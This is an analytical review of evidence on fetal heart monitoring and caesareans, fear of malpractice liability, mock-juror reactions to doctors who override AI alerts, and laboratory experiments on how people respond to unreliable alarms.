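The comparison also favours the colour system because it sets two of that system's levels against only the strictest level of the old one, and counting more levels will always catch more cases. The 79% doesn't measure how many healthy babies also had orange or red traces, which determines how many needless operations would follow. In the study by Santo and colleagues, London's readers caught 97% of acidaemia cases but called 37% of all traces abnormal.

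More categories also give readers more opportunities to disagree. In a Thai study included by Lukhele and colleagues, three physicians read 715 traces, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 with three categories but only 0.30 with five. Some of that drop may be harmless if readers were choosing between neighbouring colours that call for the same response. ACOG considers the five-colour system cumbersome and asks for more research on both systems, including how they affect the management of labour.

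### Trying reversible steps before surgery

For a Category II trace, ACOG's 2025 guideline recommends that staff try at least one simple measure, such as turning the mother on her side, before a caesarean. The recommendation is strong and rests on moderate-quality evidence.

This makes sense because the action threshold is lower for simple measures than for surgery. Suppose again that a missed case is 10 times as bad as a needless caesarean, so that surgery is worthwhile above a risk of 9.1%. If turning the mother is only a hundredth as bad as a needless caesarean and prevents a tenth of the harm from a missed case, it is worthwhile above a risk of about 1%. An indeterminate trace can therefore justify turning the mother without justifying surgery. Simple measures may also help staff decide whether to operate, because a trace that recovers when they stop the oxytocin gives them less reason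 to do so.

After an indeterminate reading, US staff have few other ways to check how the baby is doing. They seldom test blood from the baby's scalp. They can stimulate the scalp to see how the baby reacts, but ACOG reports that a 2023 Cochrane review found no clear evidence that this test is safe or effective.

Staff used to give mothers oxygen when the fetal heart trace looked worrying, and as recently as 2020 Arnold and Gawrys allowed it after other measures. ACOG now recommends against it unless the mother is short of oxygen, because a pooled analysis of 16 randomised trials found no improvement in the babies' cord blood or condition.

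The guideline leaves the hardest decision, how long to wait, to staff. It sets no time limit for any step or for watching a Category II trace, because the data do not support one. Under the guideline, staff should consider how labour is progressing and how close the woman is to giving birth. This is sensible, but two obstetricians could follow it and still operate hours apart. The guideline also gives limited protection to someone who waits, since a reviewer who knows the baby was harmed can always say the wait was too long.

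### Hospitals that reduced caesareans

Some hospitals have cut their caesarean rates substantially. Kliff and Pallaro (2025) report in *These hospitals figured out how to slash C-section rates* that 40% of healthy first-time mothers at Rochester General Hospital in New York had caesareans in 2019, when Elizabeth Bostock took over the obstetrics department. By 2025 the figure was 25%, although the national rate for first-time mothers had risen slightly. Franciscan Health Olympia Fields, in Illinois, cut its rate by a third over the same period, to 20%.

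Falls this large are hard to explain by changes in the patients alone, but it is much less clear how much staff changed their response to the monitor. Rochester began sending low-risk women to midwives in 2021 and introduced a checklist of steps to try before surgery in 2023. It also taught nurses how to position women in labour, and Bostock confronted doctors about their individual caesarean rates. Before 2019, the hospital had already stopped paying doctors more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. At Olympia Fields, managers showed doctors how their rates compared with their colleagues' and put signs on the doors of first-time mothers as a reminder that these women usually need more time.

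Kliff and Pallaro describe none of these changes as new rules for reading traces. Rochester's checklist comes closest to ACOG's approach, but the caesarean rate was already falling when the hospital introduced it. The size of the fall also suggests that other factors contributed. If worrying traces accounted for 27.3% of Rochester's caesareans, as they do nationally, they led to surgery for about 11% of these mothers in 2019. Even if staff had stopped operating because of worrying traces, the rate would have fallen by about 11 percentage points, but it fell by 15.

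Rochester's drop was also among the steepest at the 1,600 hospitals that report their rates to the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that measures hospital quality. Singling out the hospitals that improved most tends to exaggerate how well their methods would work elsewhere, because some of them started from an unusually bad year. Rochester's rate fell steadily from 2021 to 2024, so a bad starting year is less likely to explain the whole drop, though the rate rose by a few points in 2025.

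Other evidence in the article suggests that caesareans depend partly on staff. Among more than 115,000 women who tried for a vaginal birth at 25 hospitals, caesareans clustered in the early evening. Kliff and Pallaro take this as a sign that doctors were avoiding late-night deliveries. Some of the clustering could have another cause, since staff often start inductions at set times of day, and slow labours may then require a decision at about the same time. Studies have also found that caesareans decline when insurers pay the same for caesarean and vaginal births.

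The article gives no figures on how the babies did or the reasons for surgery, so it doesn't show whether staff became better at judging indeterminate traces or just operated less. Rochester's medical director for obstetrics already spends about six hours a month reviewing every caesarean. If those reviews recorded the trace category, the steps staff had tried and the baby's cord blood result, the hospital could start to answer that question.

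## Lawsuits, interviews and jury experiments: does fear of blame drive the response?

American obstetricians have a saying that the only caesarean a doctor gets sued for is the one not performed. It describes defensive practice, which is acting to reduce the risk of blame or a lawsuit rather than because the action is likely to help. The saying does not distinguish between two behaviours that need separate evidence. Hospitals may keep the monitor because they think a recorded trace protects them in court, and staff may operate on weak signals because waiting seems more dangerous to their careers than surgery. Many people now predict that doctors will follow AI alerts for fear of blame too.

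The main evidence on why hospitals still use the monitor comes from interviews and observation on wards. Economists have studied the operations by comparing places and periods with different liability rules, and legal researchers have tested how mock jurors react to AI.

### Why hospitals keep the monitor

Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse (2016), in *Electronic fetal monitoring, cerebral palsy, and caesarean section*, argue that routine monitoring and related lawsuits help keep caesarean rates high. Early advocates of the monitor believed that a lack of oxygen at birth caused most cerebral palsy, and they expected early detection to largely eliminate the condition. They ran no trials first because they thought it unethical to deny a control group the benefit. Later trials did not support their expectations, but the original belief still carries weight in court. To someone who believes a monitor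 can show a brain injury developing, an abnormal trace from the birth of a child with cerebral palsy looks like proof that somebody waited too long to act.

Sartwelle, a lawyer, makes the case more harshly in *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, written with Johnston in 2018. They argue that the monitor caused the cerebral palsy lawsuits, and that doctors now use it, without the mother's informed consent, to protect themselves from those same lawsuits. The paper is a polemic, but if the lawsuits did come after the monitor, they can't explain why hospitals bought it, though they can explain why hospitals kept it.

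In November 2025, a New York Times article by Sarah Kliff revived the argument and called the monitor the "worst test in medicine". According to WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*, Kliff attributes the monitor's continued use to fear of lawsuits, as well as to business and efficiency. *The 'worst test in medicine'?* (Caesar, 2025) quotes the obstetrician Jennifer Lincoln, who blames the lawyers and thinks the specialty is "stuck with it".

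De Vries, Low and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, studied the labour ward of a large US teaching hospital with about 4,500 births a year. Three of them spent 121 hours on the ward, and the team recorded interviews with six people who worked there. The hospital's policy supported listening to the fetal heart at intervals for low-risk women, yet most of these women were on the monitor.

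Staff brought up lawsuits, and one called them the elephant in the room. But several obstetricians resented the idea that they were mainly protecting themselves. One had cared for a mother whose baby died after a labour with intermittent monitoring, and thought no unwanted caesarean could be as bad. Such a doctor's low threshold for acting comes from a sincere judgement that a death is much worse than an operation, not from defensive practice. De Vries and colleagues concede that the fear of hurting a patient is hard to separate from the fear of being sued for it.

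Much of what they saw had little to do with either fear:

- Nearly 40 doctors took calls for low-risk women and worked with some 200 nurses. A doctor who relies on listening has to trust a nurse's word about the heartbeat, and may never have worked with that nurse before. Anyone can check a trace.
- Central screens let one nurse cover for another. Nurses going for food or to the bathroom asked a colleague to "watch" their patient, by which they meant the patient's line on the screen.
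- Nurses who fell behind with their notes could scroll back through the trace and fill in the record later.
- Few younger staff knew how to do anything else. One medical student, five weeks into a placement on the ward, did not know what intermittent monitoring was.

Surveys from other hospitals support the point about workload. *Professionals' views of fetal monitoring during labour* (Smith, Begley and colleagues, 2012) reviews 11 studies of 1,194 midwives, nurses and doctors. In an English survey, 72% of 117 midwives thought staff were more likely to choose the monitor when there were fewer midwives per woman, and 54% of 145 nurses in Michigan agreed. Smith and colleagues list litigation as a key theme in only two of the 11 studies, both based on interviews with midwives. That count probably understates the worry about litigation, since a questionnaire with fixed statements covers only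 what its designers thought to ask.

Of 446 midwives in Northern Ireland, 74% thought staff often used the monitor needlessly, and 85% would not always trust it over their own observations. Staff who doubt the monitor but still use it must have some other reason, which could as easily be a shortage of midwives as a fear of lawsuits.

Britain is a useful comparison because a public indemnity scheme pays the damages when a National Health Service (NHS) hospital loses a case. *Facilitators and barriers to the practice of intermittent auscultation fetal monitoring* (MacLellan, Ade and colleagues, 2026) reports 313 hours of observation and 37 recorded interviews at 11 maternity units in England and Wales. Midwives there still described their work as defensive. They attributed this partly to press coverage of official inquiries into maternity care, which often criticised midwives, and some felt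 that a trace would stand up better to a legal challenge. Being named in an inquiry or failing an inspection can evidently worry people as much as a court case, so the fear in Britain is broader than a fear of lawsuits.

The same units also had many practical obstacles. Hand-held devices were missing or waiting for repair, and managers moved midwives from the midwife-led units, where listening is normal, to the obstetric units, where it had almost disappeared. While the mother is pushing, a midwife is supposed to listen every five minutes as well as support her, prepare for the birth and write notes, often alone and already wearing gloves. Even so, midwives listened reliably in two units where a senior midwife coordinated every shift. Those units had the same national law and press as the others, so local organisation must matter a good deal.

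The American hospital's electronic record had automatically ordered continuous monitoring for every woman admitted. A committee of midwives, nurses and obstetricians changed the automatic order to intermittent monitoring and required staff to select a risk factor if they wanted continuous monitoring. Intermittent monitoring then became more common among suitable women, although malpractice law had not changed. Habit and convenience are the obvious explanation, but the new default may also have made staff feel safer from blame, because a midwife who monitored intermittently was now following the hospital's standing order.

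Custom and law are also hard to separate because each reinforces the other. In an earlier study of malpractice cases, members of the same team found that courts usually side with common practice when it conflicts with the best evidence. Doctors who cited their professional association's recommendations to defend departing from local practice often lost. Once nearly every hospital monitors nearly every woman, not monitoring becomes legally risky for that reason alone, which gives hospitals a reason to continue.

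I would put most weight on the observational studies here, because people are not always right about their own motives. *Intermittent auscultation versus continuous fetal monitoring*, an interview study of nurses, states that it collected views on what influences practice, and that other designs would have to establish which influences matter. Its volunteers had answered a mailing-list request and probably felt strongly about the subject. Fear of blame helps to keep the monitor in use, but nobody has measured how much it contributes compared with staffing, training and convenience.

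### How a stored trace helps both sides in court

To win a malpractice case, a family generally has to show that staff departed from accepted practice and that the departure caused the injury. A trace can help prove both because it records the heart rate minute by minute. The family's expert can point to the moment when the pattern changed and ask why the baby was not delivered within half an hour. One obstetrician told De Vries and colleagues that after any bad outcome the question is always when the doctor could have done a caesarean. An expert looking for a warning will usually find one, since the average labour at one US unit was in Category II for 42% of the time.

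The defence can use the same ambiguity. Its expert can call the same stretch of trace indeterminate, point to the healthy variability and argue, correctly, that most babies with such a trace are fine. Another doctor on the ward remarked that almost anyone can find a way to read a good trace as bad, or a bad one as good. The family still has an advantage, because readers who know that a baby was harmed judge its trace more harshly.

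Without a monitor, the record is what the midwife wrote down. A midwife in one of the studies that Smith and colleagues reviewed described this as "your word against theirs". British inquiries have repeatedly criticised poor notes of intermittent listening. Notes made late are easy to challenge, and MacLellan and colleagues watched midwives scribble readings on paper and enter them into a computer long afterwards because the wireless connection was weak or the laptops were all in use.

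It is unclear whether a trace protects staff on balance. The obstetrician who described the question about timing did not think it did, because experts disagree so much. Smith and colleagues point out that a midwife who attaches the monitor because she cannot stay in the room cannot watch it either, so it may record an hour of abnormal heartbeats that nobody noticed. They suggest hand-held devices that store or print each reading. These devices could also be used to test the legal explanation. If midwives avoid listening mainly because it leaves no proof, some should return to it when they can get a printout.

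A caesarean protects staff from blame more dependably than a trace does. It ends the delay they could be blamed for, and a mother who sued over the operation would have to prove that it was unnecessary. The same obstetrician knew of no colleagues who had been sued for an unnecessary caesarean and wondered how anyone would define one.

### What happened to caesareans when liability changed

If fear of lawsuits drives caesareans, there should be fewer of them where the law makes lawsuits less threatening. US states have changed their malpractice rules at different times, so economists can compare births before and after a reform with births over the same period in states that kept their rules the same.

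Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied millions of births from 1989 to 2001. Their results do not fit the obstetricians' saying. Caesareans rose after states capped noneconomic damages (payments for pain and suffering), which made lawsuits cheaper to lose. Caesareans fell after states reformed the "deep pockets" rule, which lets a patient collect the whole award from any one defendant who was partly at fault, typically the richest. The reform makes each defendant pay closer to its own share. Currie and MacLeod also found that complications of labour rose after the caps and fell after the deep-pockets reforms.

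These results make sense if liability also discourages needless surgery. A caesarean can injure the mother, so a doctor who expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid operating without good cause. A cap on damages weakens that reason. Ending the deep-pockets rule may strengthen it, because the hospital's money no longer covers the doctor's share of the damages. Lawsuits can therefore raise the action threshold by penalizing needless operations, as well as lower it by penalizing misses, and on this evidence the first effect was at least as large.

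Currie and MacLeod also looked at high-risk and low-risk births separately. According to Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008), the reforms had less effect on high-risk births, where Currie and MacLeod assumed doctors have less choice about what to do. We would expect this difference if the law works by changing doctors' discretionary decisions, and it makes an unrelated change in the reforming states a less likely explanation for the result.

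A simpler comparison also fails to support the saying. Safrin (2018), in *The C-Section Epidemic*, compared the overall caesarean rate in states with damage caps to the overall rate in states without them. Women in states with caps were no less likely to have a caesarean. States differ in the age and health of their mothers, among other things, and these differences could hide a modest effect. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that lawsuits are the main reason one in three births is by caesarean.

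Caps on damages are a weak test of fear, however. Insurance pays most awards, so limiting their size does little for the individual doctor, who can still be sued. Caps also don't reduce the other burdens of a lawsuit, which an obstetrician interviewed by De Vries and colleagues described as lost time, emotional energy, and attention to family and other patients.

The US military provides a stronger test because some of its patients could not sue at all. During the period studied in *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019), active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their family members could, and so could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber found that immunity from lawsuits reduced the intensity of hospital care in general by about 5%, with no sign of harm to patients. If caesareans fell by the same proportion, removing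 every lawsuit would lower a national rate of 32% to a little over 30%.

Childbirth did not follow even that pattern. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020), Frakes and Gruber compared births to the same mother under different liability rules, and used the closure of military hospitals, which pushed women into civilian ones. They found suggestive evidence that immunity increased caesareans, the same direction of effect that Currie and MacLeod found. The main weakness is that patients who sue over care in a military hospital sue the government, not the doctor, so even the doctors without immunity were less exposed than an obstetrician in private practice.

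Studies of lawsuits themselves, rather than the rules, come closer to what doctors report. Tussing and Wojtowycz (1997), using New York births from 1986, linked greater malpractice pressure to more caesareans. A comparison between places cannot fully rule out other explanations, because places with many lawsuits may also have had riskier births or more interventionist hospitals. Dranove and Watanabe (2010), in *Influence and Deterrence*, avoided part of this problem by following Florida obstetricians over time. Obstetricians performed more caesareans after they or a colleague were sued, but the increase was small and soon faded. Fear therefore seems to change behaviour in the weeks after a lawsuit.

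These findings and the interviews could both be right if fear of lawsuits has become part of ordinary practice everywhere. Residents may learn when to operate from older doctors who learned it under the threat of lawsuits, then take the habit to states with gentler laws. Comparisons between states would then find little difference, even if lawsuits had originally raised the national rate. This could be true, but it is a convenient defense of the legal explanation because hardly any available data could contradict it. The simpler explanation is that doctors overestimate how much lawsuits affect their decisions to operate.

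All these studies also count caesareans done for any reason, most of which have nothing to do with the monitor. A worrying trace is the recorded reason for about a quarter of first caesareans, so an effect on those alone could be too diluted to detect. A better study would check whether a change in liability alters what staff do after a Category II trace, and whether the babies they deliver are more or less likely to have acidaemia.

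### How mock jurors judge doctors who override AI

Failing to act on an AI alert is harder to defend to a jury than failing to act on a fetal trace, because experts can disagree about what a trace meant. An alert that read "possible bleed" at 2:14 is hard to explain away once the patient has died of a bleed.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 US adults each read one of four short stories about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system. The advice was either standard care or something unusual, the doctor either accepted or rejected it, and the patient was always harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no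 similar protection. Participants apparently treated the AI's advice as one of the things a reasonable doctor follows.

The experiment that most closely resembles an alert case is *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025). More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56.3% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. The 50.0% figure is not clearly different from the result with no AI. The lung cancer case followed the same pattern, as 65.2% sided with the patient when no AI was involved and 78.7% did when the radiologist had overridden the AI.

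So overriding a correct alert made the radiologist look worse, while agreeing with a mistaken all-clear gave little or no protection. A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued would lean towards following alerts but would gain much less from relying on an all-clear.

The jurors' reaction is real, but it is large enough to change only decisions that were already close. In the brain-bleed story, the chance of losing was about 30% higher after an override. Suppose a doctor's personal loss from a miss rises by the same proportion, and that a miss is otherwise 10 times as bad as a needless action. The threshold for acting then falls from 9.1% to about 7.2%. Only 6.5% of the fetal program's alerts in the earlier example were correct, so this doctor would still not operate on the alert alone.

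Bernstein and colleagues also tested a remedy by telling some participants how often the AI's positive findings were wrong. Support for the patient dropped from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain-bleed case, but only from 78.7% to 73.1% in the cancer case, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that records how many of its alerts turn out to be false could at least show that record to a jury.

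In both experiments, people read short stories and answered individually. Real jurors hear days of testimony and deliberate together, and most claims never reach a jury. Every story ended with a harmed patient. Neither study asked how people judge a doctor who follows a false alert and performs a needless operation. Saying that the law favours over-intervention would require that comparison.

The larger gap is that experiments with mock jurors cannot show what doctors do. Albright's study of Kentucky judges is still the best evidence on real decisions by people worried about blame. If Albright is right that the recommendation let judges share the blame, then in both Kentucky and the jury experiments, advice changes the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes the decision. But Kentucky's recommendation encouraged leniency, while a medical alert usually pushes towards caution. Judges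 also answer to voters and the press more than to malpractice lawyers. The study makes it plausible that AI alerts will change doctors' behaviour through blame as well as information, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Who pays when AI harms a patient

In October 2026, without waiting for better evidence, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework that divides responsibility for harm from clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also criticizes indemnification clauses, the parts of a vendor's contract that shift the cost of claims to the customer.

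The following month, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants hospitals and insurers that require staff to use a particular product to be held responsible for the resulting errors. One of its examples is an AI system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to check.

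That example is a fair argument for moving some of the blame away from the overseer. An overseer who cannot see the inputs cannot catch the mistake, and punishing that person will not help the next one catch it. Disclosure would also help if other jurors respond as those in the brain-bleed experiment did.

If "as intended" means that a law protects a doctor who follows an alert but not one who overrides it, overriding becomes legally riskier, compared with following, than it is today. Such a law could encourage the needless interventions that people now blame on lawsuits. To avoid this, the law would have to protect a doctor who considers an alert and reasonably decides against it. It would also have to keep some penalty for carelessness, since the studies of childbirth suggest that removing liability can increase surgery.

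Developers have been shifting the blame to doctors. In an Alabama wrongful-death case described by Bettelheim, the developer of a tool that screened patients for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. But where a clause like the Alabama one holds up, a company can sell a tool that produces many false alerts and leave doctors responsible for every alert they ignore.

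## Laboratory experiments on alarms

In a laboratory, researchers can set how often an alarm is correct, the penalty for each mistake and whether people find out that they made one, which they can't do when they study hospital records. Participants usually watch for faults with the help of an imperfect alarm while doing a second task, so attending to the alarm takes attention away from that task. They earn a little money for good performance and can't be sued for their mistakes.

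### What false alarms and misses do to attention

Meyer based the distinction between compliance and reliance partly on a 2001 experiment in which people used a warning system poorly whether or not its warnings were valid. If compliance and reliance are separate, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the prediction on 32 students, who steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the other 40 trials, so 56% of its alarms were correct. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew which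 kind of error to expect.

As predicted, misses did not harm compliance. People with the miss-prone alarm responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). People who had frequent false alarms took 1.69 seconds. People with no alarm were quicker than that, at 0.91 seconds, and detected failures more accurately.

But false alarms affected reliance too. People with the false-alarm-prone system had no need to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent, because silence always meant that the gauge was fine. Yet they steered worse than people with the perfect alarm, even before anything had sounded. Dixon and colleagues give a similar account of *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, which tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone. Frequent false alarms drew their gaze towards the instruments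 and away from their other tasks.

One weakness of the student experiment is that the false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so students may have glanced at the gauge early to prepare for an almost certain alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, since preparation should have made the students faster, not slower.

A later experiment with 60 students used alarms that made both kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Participants looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each with a red label for "target" or a green one for "no target". In two groups, the green labels were correct 90% of the time. People relied on them when 95% of the red labels were correct, but hardly at all when only 75% were. Changing the accuracy of the green labels had no clear effect on how people responded to red ones. Participants learned after every image whether they had been right, so the fact that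 false alarms are often easier to notice than misses cannot fully explain this result.

Other experiments found no such spillover. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that more false alerts reduced student pilots' compliance but improved their performance on the other task. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce reliance. When false alarms reduce both, staff respond late to the alarm and still have to watch everything themselves.

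### How often people respond to a poor alarm

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were correct, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all alarms or none.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are correct makes poor use of information, though it seems reasonable. Suppose 30% of alarms are correct, ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, and people cannot tell the two apart. Ignoring every alarm would give the right decision 70% of the time, while responding to a random 30% of them would do so only 58% of the time.

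How quickly people respond to an alarm also depends on how often it is correct. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), which reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Containers passed a control point, where a red light indicated a fault and a green light indicated none. Participants decided whether to send each container back while also doing mental arithmetic. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one. The alarm always had the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%). Only the share of faulty containers differed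 between groups, which made red lights correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was correct. By the second half, they responded to only 16% of alarms when 10% were correct, but to nearly all of them when 70% or more were correct. Most of the students (35) either responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%, and the other 21 fell in between. The averages at the lower levels of accuracy look like probability matching, which means responding to alarms about as often as they are correct, but most individuals did not do this. Three people responded to nearly every alarm even though half or more were false.

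Differences in preparation may explain why the 1995 experiment had a much larger share of matchers. Manzey and colleagues gave people 100 practice decisions, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then told them exactly how often the alarm was correct, so they had less reason to hedge.

Most of these experiments compare people who have good alarms with people who have poor ones, not the same person before and after many alarms, although the results are often cited as evidence of alarm fatigue. Manzey and colleagues did look for changes over time. When people could not check the alarms, the gap between their responses to good and poor alarms widened in the second half of the session. When they could check, they ignored fewer alarms in the second half. Both changes look more like learning than exhaustion. However, a session of an hour or two cannot reproduce months of shifts on a noisy ward.

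### Checking the alarm, and what workload does to it

In the second experiment, 80 people could look at the data behind each light before deciding. A check always gave the right answer, but it took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. Almost nobody ignored alarms any more. Even when only 10% of alarms were correct, people checked nearly all of them and made the right decision after 98% of them.

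Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", but the payment scheme suggests it was fairly sensible. In the group with the worst alarm, about 4 of the 42 alarms per 100 containers were correct. Ignoring them all would have earned about 17 points less than getting every decision right. When alarms were correct half the time or less, people who could check completed about 14 fewer arithmetic tasks than those in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points. Checking therefore nearly broke even with the worst alarm. When 30% of alarms were correct, checking was worth about 56 points, clearly more than the points lost on arithmetic.

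People seemed to respond to the red light itself as well as to the risk it indicated. They checked almost every red light with a 10% chance of being a real fault, but only about 40% of green lights with a 7% chance of hiding one. When the chance of a hidden fault was 14%, it was not clear that they checked green lights more often. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that a recommendation makes departing from it less attractive, though a red light may also simply draw attention.

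Doubling the time a check took to about 14 seconds had little effect on the 60 people in the third experiment. Adding another task had a larger effect in the fourth experiment, which involved another 60 people. Those with the worst alarm now ignored most of its warnings. When green lights were wrong 7% of the time, the share that people checked fell from about 40% to 9%. But when 30% or 50% of alarms were correct, checking was still the most common response. These comparisons are between separate experiments, so differences between the groups of participants may have contributed.

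A heavier workload on a labour ward, then, probably makes staff less likely to examine the trace before they accept or dismiss an alert. However, participants in the laboratory could always find out whether an alarm was correct by checking, while staff who re-examine an ambiguous trace often cannot.

### Alarms with more than two levels

A graded alarm has at least one intermediate level, such as an amber light for a possible fault. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk say in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that three-level alarms can reduce some of the problems of ordinary two-level ones. The idea goes back to a 1988 experiment with only four participants, which found a benefit when workload was high.

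A larger experiment compared the two designs in 60 people doing the chemical plant task. Both alarms reacted to the same containers, but the graded one divided its alerts into 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings, most of them false. When people could not check the alerts, those with the ordinary alarm acted on about two-thirds of them. Those with the graded alarm acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, and made fewer mistakes. When people could check, both groups made equally few mistakes, but those with the graded alarm got more of their other work done. They checked 92% of amber warnings but acted on most red alarms without checking.

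Another experiment with 60 people compared four designs when 30% of containers were faulty. Nobody could check.

| Alarm | Share of alerts that were correct | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, two levels | Red 43% | Acted on some |
| Three levels | Red 88%, amber 29% | Acted on nearly all red and some amber |
| Four levels | Red 88%, upper warning 50%, lower warning 18% | Acted on nearly all red, ignored nearly all lower warnings, split on upper warnings |
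| Strict, two levels | Red 69% | Acted on all |

The three-level alarm was not clearly better than the sensitive two-level one. People had no basis for deciding which amber warnings to act on, so they acted on only some of them. The four-level alarm did better, largely because people simplified it. Of 14 people, 10 ignored nearly all of the lowest warnings, and half acted on nearly all of the upper ones.

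People missed the fewest faults with the strict two-level alarm, even though the alarm itself missed many by design. Its settings imply that it gave no alert for about 8 of every 30 faulty containers, compared with about 1 in 30 for the sensitive alarm. People made up for the alarm's misses by acting on every alert.

This experiment does not show that hospitals should make their alarms stricter. It penalized misses and needless actions equally, so an alert that was correct 43% of the time was not worth acting on. If a miss were 10 times as bad as a needless action, the best policy would be to act on every alert from the sensitive alarm. Ugarov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* that there is little guidance on where to set an alarm's threshold beyond assuming that people weigh the two errors equally. Their laboratory experiment measures demand for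 warnings of different quality, which could help replace that assumption with evidence.

An intermediate alert level seems most useful when it prompts a check that people can make. Without such a check, it helps only if the alerts at that level are clearly worth acting on or clearly safe to ignore. In four experiments reported in Colcombe's dissertation, graded alerts did not make up for the harm done by the additional false alarms that a low threshold produces.

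### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

In a "cry wolf" effect, false alarms make people ignore true ones or respond late. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect among controllers at work in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. Each alert warned that two aircraft might come too close together, and 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Many controllers had already acted before the alert sounded.

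This is a reason not to assume that false alarms always make people less responsive, but it conflicts with the laboratory results less than it may seem to. Overall, 53% of the alerts were correct, well above the 25% at which Getty and colleagues found people slowing down. Controllers also had the radar in front of them, so they were more like the participants who could check an alarm than those who could not. Their early responses suggest that the alert was often a backup for something they had already noticed.

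The study compared only five facilities, and those with more false alerts may have had more experienced controllers or lighter traffic. Its alerts were also right about half the time, whereas *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. The five-facility study therefore provides little evidence about how controllers treat a system that is almost never right.

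*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisance alerts. The estimate is based partly on how often and when controllers responded. It cannot show whether controllers ignored alerts they should have acted on, because such alerts could have been counted as nuisances.

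### Why behaviour on labour wards looks different

Laboratory participants who cannot check a poor alarm often learn to ignore it, whereas obstetric staff often decide to operate on weak evidence. Part of this contrast disappears when the comparison is limited to alarms. In the trials where monitoring increased caesareans, staff read a raw trace without alarms. INFANT, which added alerts, found slightly more scalp blood tests and no clear rise in caesareans. This is much like the second Berlin experiment, in which people checked unreliable alarms.

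The consequences of mistakes could explain much of the remaining difference. If an alarm is correct 30% of the time, it is better to ignore it when a miss and a needless response are equally bad, as in the laboratory, but better to act on it when a miss is 10 times as bad. Delivery room staff could therefore act on such an alarm even if they had no fear or bias.

Researchers have tested the effects of the burden of checking and the consequences of mistakes more than the other explanations. The experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed found that people adjust to how bad a mistake would be, but not enough. The Berlin experiments varied how long a check took and how busy people were, but not how bad a miss was. When misses are much worse than false alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm, as airlines already do for collision warnings in the cockpit.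 On a labour ward, it might make sense to require staff to turn the mother on her side after every alert, but requiring surgery would be harmful because only 6.5% of the fetal program's alerts would be correct.

Feedback in the laboratory also differs from feedback on labour wards. A buzzer or a coloured screen signalled participants' errors, so they could learn quickly that an alarm was poor. An obstetrician seldom finds out for certain whether a caesarean was necessary, even from a normal cord blood result. In *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer tested feedback as a remedy for people who rely too little on an alarm. To explain what happens on labour wards, researchers would need to study over-reliance instead, by letting people act on a poor alarm and hiding from some of them whether the action was needed.

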